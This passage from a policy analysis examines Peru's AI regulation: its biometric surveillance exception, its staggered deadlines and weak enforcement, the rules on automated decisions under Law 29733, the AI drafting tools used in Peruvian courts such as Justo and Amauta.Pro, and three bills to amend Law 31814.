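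The exception in the AI regulation is looser than the phone-tracking decree that Guerrero and Morachimo opposed, because it requires neither a flagrant crime nor a judge's review. It also resembles the 2020 bill they criticised for extending phone tracking to preliminary investigations, but it affects everyone who walks past a camera rather than the owner of one phone.

*La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a study by CELE, a centre for freedom of expression at the Universidad de Palermo in Argentina, makes a similar criticism. It compares the Peruvian list with the EU's, which allows live identification to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. CELE objects that Peru's list is too long and that no judge has to give prior authorisation. It also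 fears that police could use the exception at protests if some participants are under investigation.

The regulation bans mass surveillance that has no legal basis or that affects rights disproportionately. CELE is therefore less convincing when it reads the regulation as allowing such surveillance whenever a law authorises it. The regulation's weakness is that nobody has to assess proportionality before the surveillance starts.

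The wording of the biometric ban is also a problem. Access Now and Hiperderecho had asked the government to distinguish identification, which compares a person with a database, from categorisation, which assigns a person to a group. The final text instead bans identification "for the categorisation" of people. A mayor could argue that a search for wanted criminals identifies them without categorising anyone, and so is allowed. That reading is probably wrong, because it would make the exception for criminal investigations largely unnecessary, but clearer wording would have ruled it out.

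Police who fall within the exception may also avoid the duties for high-risk systems. The draft listed biometric identification as high risk, but the final list omits it, so those duties apply only if the general clause on fundamental rights covers it. However, the exception only lifts the ban and does not itself authorise police to use biometric identification. The AI regulation leaves in force Law 29733, which requires consent or an authorising law for biometric data, and a decree does not obviously count as such a law.

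### Deadlines and supervision

The government staggered the duties but not the bans. All the prohibitions have applied since 22 January 2026, including to municipalities. The duties on transparency, supervision and impact assessment arrive later, counted from the day after publication:

| Deadline | Public bodies | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Central government, Congress, courts, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
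| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, social health insurance, state companies | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A, B and C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| September 2030 | None | All other uses |

The duties are optional for municipalities of types D to G. The regulation also exempts AI for national defence and security if it complies with principles such as proportionality and accountability. This exemption was not in the May 2024 draft, so the comments' warning about national security came true only later.

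Banks were among the first companies affected, and their deadline to comply passed on 10 September 2026, as Ramirez Huancayo (2026) reported in *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers must now tell them in advance and have someone who can overrule the result, but it need not study the system's effects on borrowers' rights. Software that only detects fraud does not count as high risk.

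The Secretariat cannot fine the bank for ignoring these duties. Gutiérrez and Hurtado note that it has no power to inspect or punish private companies and must rely on other bodies, such as the consumer protection agency, the data protection authority and the cybercrime police. When public bodies fail to comply, the Secretariat reports them to the Comptroller General. Relying on other bodies can work where another law already applies, since the data protection authority can fine a bank for misusing personal data, but it works badly for duties that exist only in the AI regulation, such as keeping a record of how a system works.

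### Too weak or too heavy

CELE considers the controls on the state few and weak, partly because it misreads the regulation as placing transparency duties mainly on private companies. The regulation's definitions of developer and deployer include public bodies. These bodies have their own timetable for the transparency duties and, unlike companies, must assess the impact of high-risk systems.

Others think the government asked too much of companies. At a seminar in July 2026 that Gutiérrez and Hurtado summarise, Mejía described Law 31814 as a brief declaration of principles without concrete obligations. He thought the draft regulation of November 2024 made demands on the private sector that a law meant to promote AI could not support, and that the final version sought a compromise by placing the heavier duties on the state. Gutiérrez, who moderated, asked whether even the final version exceeds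 the law, since it contains bans and obligations that one would expect Congress to enact. Mejía expects companies to argue that it does once somebody tries to enforce their duties.

The objection is persuasive against the duties on companies, because Law 31814 provides little basis for them beyond its general principles. It is weaker against the duties on ministries, because the executive can normally tell its own offices how to work. If a court fully accepted the objection, Hiperderecho would lose even the qualified ban on live identification and would have to rely again on Law 29733, as it did in its complaint about Lima's cameras.

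Public bodies have a more practical reason to find the regulation burdensome, because they must pay for it from their existing budgets. The Secretariat has also struggled to keep up. The government approved a national AI strategy in April 2026, within its deadline, but the ethical guidelines, due around the start of June, were still pending in mid-July. Nobody had yet developed the planned scheme for testing new systems under supervision.

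The rules may change before most of the duties apply. Mejía counted nearly fifty AI bills in Congress, and Ugarte Mamani's *Ley que modifica el artículo 4 de la Ley 31814* would amend the article on the Secretariat. Montezuma (2026) reports in *Tablero digital 2026* that the executive has also asked Congress for powers to legislate on digital governance and cybersecurity. It is unclear whether any authority has yet acted against a company or public body for breaking the AI regulation.

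## Automated decisions by the state

Law 29733 already had a rule on automated decisions when the government began to regulate AI. Article 23 gives people a right to "objective treatment". They can refuse a decision that has legal effects or affects them significantly if it is "based solely on processing of personal data" meant to evaluate their personality or conduct. The right does not cover decisions made in negotiating, signing or carrying out a contract, or in assessing candidates for public jobs, although people may still defend their point of view. A bank can therefore probably use software alone to decide whether to approve a loan.

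A new regulation of Law 29733, in force since 31 March 2025, describes the right more broadly. Its article 87 covers decisions, "automated or not", that have legal effects, discriminate against someone or affect them significantly. It specifically includes decisions that software makes without human intervention by evaluating or predicting a person's work, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Anyone who uses personal data to make a decision about someone without their participation must also tell them "as soon as possible", according to the text in the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos' *Compendio sobre Protección de Datos Personales* (2025).

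A person who objects must first write to the company or public body, which normally has ten working days to reply. If it refuses or does not reply, the person can complain to the data protection authority or file for habeas data, a court action that protects personal information. The authority has thirty working days to decide after the company or public body answers the complaint, and can take thirty more in a complex case.

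Neither article gives a right to an explanation or to review by a human. The right of access covers which data an organisation holds, how and why it collected them and who received them, but not how its software used them. Someone who does not know why a program rated them badly will struggle to defend their point of view. The AI regulation requires an explanation only for high-risk systems whose decisions affect human rights.

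### Decisions that a human signs

Because of the word "solely", many decisions can fall outside article 23. If a program recommends refusing a benefit and an official signs the refusal, the agency can argue that the decision was based partly on the official's judgement, even if the official spent only ten seconds on it.

The words "automated or not" in article 87 seem to close this gap, but read literally they would let people refuse any decision with legal effects, including a court judgment or a parking fine. The government cannot have intended that, and a regulation cannot easily extend a right beyond the law it implements. A more workable reading is that the right still applies when an official signs a decision but adds nothing to the software's result. It is unclear whether the authority has adopted that reading.

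Article 23 is also limited to evaluations of personality or conduct. A program that closes a file because a register lists a party as dead evaluates neither, so the article would probably not apply even if no human saw the order.

### What Hiperderecho found in the courts

The courts show how these rules might work in practice. In *¿Hacia dónde vamos con la justicIA?*, León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo (2025) studied AI in the Peruvian judiciary for Hiperderecho, with funding from Derechos Digitales. They used replies to information requests, public contracts, press releases, the judiciary's internal resolutions, and project staff's statements in interviews and at conferences. Guerrero was not an author.

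The December 2025 text is an updated edition. The first, León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo's *Hacia dónde vamos con la justicIA* (2025), came out in July and analysed the two drafts of the AI regulation. The update added the final text. Both editions describe six systems:

| System | Court | Purpose | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucuy Ricuy | Eight pilot courts | Read complaints of gender violence and track cases | Abandoned in 2022 |
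| Justo | Lima Norte, later 13 courts | Draft orders closing cases when a party has died | Halted |
| Amauta.Pro | Lima Norte | Draft protection orders in cases of family violence | In use since September 2024 |
| Curia | A chamber of the Supreme Court | Draft rulings on forced collection of debts by public bodies | Presented in March 2025, being extended |
| Iudex IA | Lima | Draft decisions on civil claims | Presented in 2025 |
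| Mikuna IA | Lima | Draft decisions on child support | Presented in 2025 |

Five of the six systems draft orders or rulings, though none was meant to issue a ruling without a judge. Some of the drafts concern matters such as protecting a woman from her partner or child support, where a judge who trusts the draft too much could do real harm.

Tucuy Ricuy was the most expensive failure. In October 2021 the judiciary signed a contract worth 1.4 million soles with an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, the only bidder. The contract required at least 85 per cent accuracy but included no stage for testing or adjusting the tool. Work stopped in March 2022, though the court in Callao was still asking to use the system in April. The judiciary accepted two of the eight deliverables, paid about 490,000 soles and ended the contract by mutual agreement in August.

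Amauta.Pro got much further. It takes information from the electronic case file, identifies the type of violence and the victim's level of risk, and fills in one of five templates. It bases the risk rating partly on the accused person's reported actions, so it comes closer than the others to the evaluation of conduct that article 23 covers. When the Lima Norte court demonstrated the system at a conference in 2024, it showed the audience a complainant's full name, address, identity number and phone number.

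León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo want the courts to stop treating software as the solution to structural problems such as corruption and workload. They want the courts to discuss its risks seriously, including biased training data, invented precedents, and judges who accept a suggestion because a computer made it. They also warn that a company may refuse to let outsiders audit its software, which matters for Iudex IA and Mikuna IA because a private firm, TIMIX, developed both.

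They argue that safeguards can vary with the stage at which a court uses software, since using it to find documents is less risky than using it to choose an outcome. They cite a survey in which only 2 per cent of respondents thought that fully automating any stage would make decisions fairer.

### Justo, from the case file to the judge

Justo is the simplest of the six systems and the one the study documents best. The judiciary's corporate development office built it in early 2022, and that July the judiciary's governing council approved a pilot in Lima Norte, the court district for the north of the capital, for cases of violence against women and family members. It works in four steps:

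1. **Input.** The program goes through open case files and extracts the details of the parties.
2. **Check.** It asks Reniec, the national identity registry, whether any of them has died.
3. **Draft.** If one has, it prepares an order closing the case and emails a court official to say that a draft is waiting.
4. **Review.** The official assesses the draft and adds it to the courts' case system, and the judge reviews and signs it.

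Lima Norte has not published its rules for reviewing the drafts. The neighbouring Lima court, which adopted Justo in December 2023, requires its staff to verify each draft and edit it where necessary. The court uses a general template and a second one, for cases in which the victim has died, that keeps the protection measures in place.

The registry check is the weak point. In late 2022 the judiciary's IT department recommended suspending the project because it was not sure Reniec's information on deaths was reliable. The development office thought Reniec's emergency measures had made the problem manageable. The IT department eventually agreed to continue, but repeated its concerns about the data.

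If the Reniec registry wrongly lists a violent man as dead, Justo will propose closing the case against him, and the woman who reported him may lose her protection. The judge's signature prevents this only if someone checks the death against another source, such as a death certificate, because a judge who just compares the draft with the Reniec result will repeat the error.

The plan also involved uploading case data to Google Drive, first for 2018 and then monthly. These were files on domestic violence, so the courts should have had to explain why they needed an outside company's storage and who could open the folders.

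The original schedule allowed one month to install Justo and another to evaluate it. Within weeks, and before any evaluation was public, the development office asked to extend Justo to seven more courts. The judiciary said in reply to Hiperderecho's information request that it had used Justo in eight courts in 2023 and added five in 2024. By the end of 2025 the project had stopped because of further problems with Reniec, and the judiciary was seeking permission to use the registry's search service again.

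An internal report from 2023, which Hiperderecho also obtained, gives the only figures on performance. Justo had processed 68,834 files in Lima, with an "effective" rate of 95.18 per cent, and 100,724 in Arequipa, with a rate of 97.54 per cent. The meaning of "effective" is unclear and could be correct drafts or just completed searches. If it means correct drafts, about 3,300 files in Lima did not get a correct draft. The Lima figure dates from before the court formally adopted the system, so it probably comes from tests.

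In 2023 a resolution by the Lima court gave the impression that the court was already using Justo successfully for other tasks, such as ending child support after the child's death. But the internal report behind the resolution describes four people examining 100 files to see whether Justo could do this.

### Delay and workload

The judiciary has good reasons to want these tools. The courts receive more cases each year than they resolve, partly because they lack money and staff. In September 2024, only 13.2 per cent of Peruvians said they trusted the judiciary. In cases of violence, issuing an order faster can protect someone sooner. The judiciary's digital government plan proposes automating repetitive tasks and giving staff some help with work that requires legal knowledge.

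Some judges would use AI even without an official system. The Lima court reported that its judges were drafting orders, including protection measures for victims of violence, with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Bing. A tool that the court can inspect is probably safer than a public chatbot, provided the court actually tests it.

The evidence that the official tools save time comes from the people who run them. The president of the Lima Norte court said Amauta.Pro drafts an order in 40 seconds, compared with two or three hours by hand. The project's coordinator said one worker had gone from two drafts a day to four an hour, including about 15 minutes for review. Curia's developers promise a draft ruling in a minute on average.

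Drafting may well be much faster, since most of an order follows a template. But at four drafts an hour, the worker would produce 32 in an eight-hour day, sixteen times as many as before, and nobody has published figures showing a comparable increase in the orders the court issued. Hearings, notifications and missing documents also cause delays, and these programs do not affect them. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo found no public statistics comparing the courts' output before and after Justo was introduced.

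### Should the courts have their own rules?

In 2024 Hiperderecho asked the government to exempt the courts from the AI regulation so that the courts could have their own rules. The best argument for this is judicial independence. The Secretariat that supervises AI belongs to the prime minister's office, and judges should not need the executive's approval for software used to decide cases against the executive. Curia, for example, drafts rulings in disputes over debts that public bodies are trying to collect.

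Separate rules would protect judges from the executive, but somebody inside the judiciary would have to enforce them, and Hiperderecho's later study makes the proposal look riskier. The judiciary's General Management warned that the chamber behind Curia had no power to set up its own technical committee and that the project was missing from the digital government plan. The governing council told managers to work with the chamber anyway. Lima and Lima Norte each created an AI laboratory, although nobody had defined what either laboratory was allowed to do. Lima Norte also planned to bring other courts into its laboratory and supervise them.

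The final AI regulation covers the courts, whose deadline passed in September 2026. But software that supports judges is no longer on the high-risk list, so the stricter duties apply only if a system falls under the general clause on fundamental rights. Whether it does depends partly on how hard the system is to supervise. A court could argue that supervision is easy because a judge signs every order, and the same argument weakens article 23.

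### Bills to amend Law 31814

Three bills would change Law 31814, the law behind the AI regulation. Jhakeline Ugarte Mamani's bill, number 13553/2025-CR of 12 December 2025, would change very little. The law requires the Secretariat to promote a collaborative AI "ecosystem", and the bill would require that ecosystem to be "progressive" and protective of rights too. Borda Gonzales (2026) gave the justice ministry's non-binding opinion on the bill in *Informe Legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR* on 2 March 2026. He found the bill constitutional but poorly justified, with no analysis of its effects, and recommended sending his opinion to the congressional committee on decentralisation.

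Elizabeth Medina Hermosilla of the party Somos Perú signed a more substantial bill, *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814*, on 10 November 2025. It proposes principles of transparency and non-discrimination, due process for people affected by automated decisions, and liability for harm to consumers. Developers would have to enter high-risk systems in a national register before putting them on the market. Medina Hermosilla wrongly says in her justification that the AI regulation leaves out private developers. The bill would still give their duties a firmer legal basis by putting them in a statute, though it sets no penalties.

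The bill by David Jiménez Heredia of Fuerza Popular, from February 2026, would do most for people affected by automated decisions. Jiménez Heredia, in *Proyecto de Ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, would require public bodies and companies to tell people when AI made or assisted a decision that significantly affects them. People could then ask for a meaningful explanation of the general criteria and for review by a competent human. The bill would also require:

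- a public register of high-risk systems;
- an impact assessment before anyone uses such a system, including in the private sector;
- internal and external audits;
- clauses on transparency and auditing in public contracts for AI.

The word "assisted" would solve much of the problem with signatures. A court using Justo would have to tell the parties that software had helped with the order, and could explain the order in one sentence: "The registry lists this person as dead." A woman who knew her attacker was alive could then correct the mistake. Explaining a ruling drafted by Curia would be harder, because a generative model does not follow a single rule that the court could state.

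The bill would make any breach of Law 31814 or its regulation punishable under each sector's existing rules, but it lists no specific offences or fines. The duty to explain a decision could therefore be as hard to enforce as the duties in the AI regulation. The bill provides no extra money, so the same public bodies would have to pay for the audits from their current budgets.

It is unclear whether Congress has debated or voted on any of the three bills, or whether Guerrero or Hiperderecho has commented on them. The first edition of Hiperderecho's study reviewed six bills on AI in the courts and the public sector, but it predates these three.
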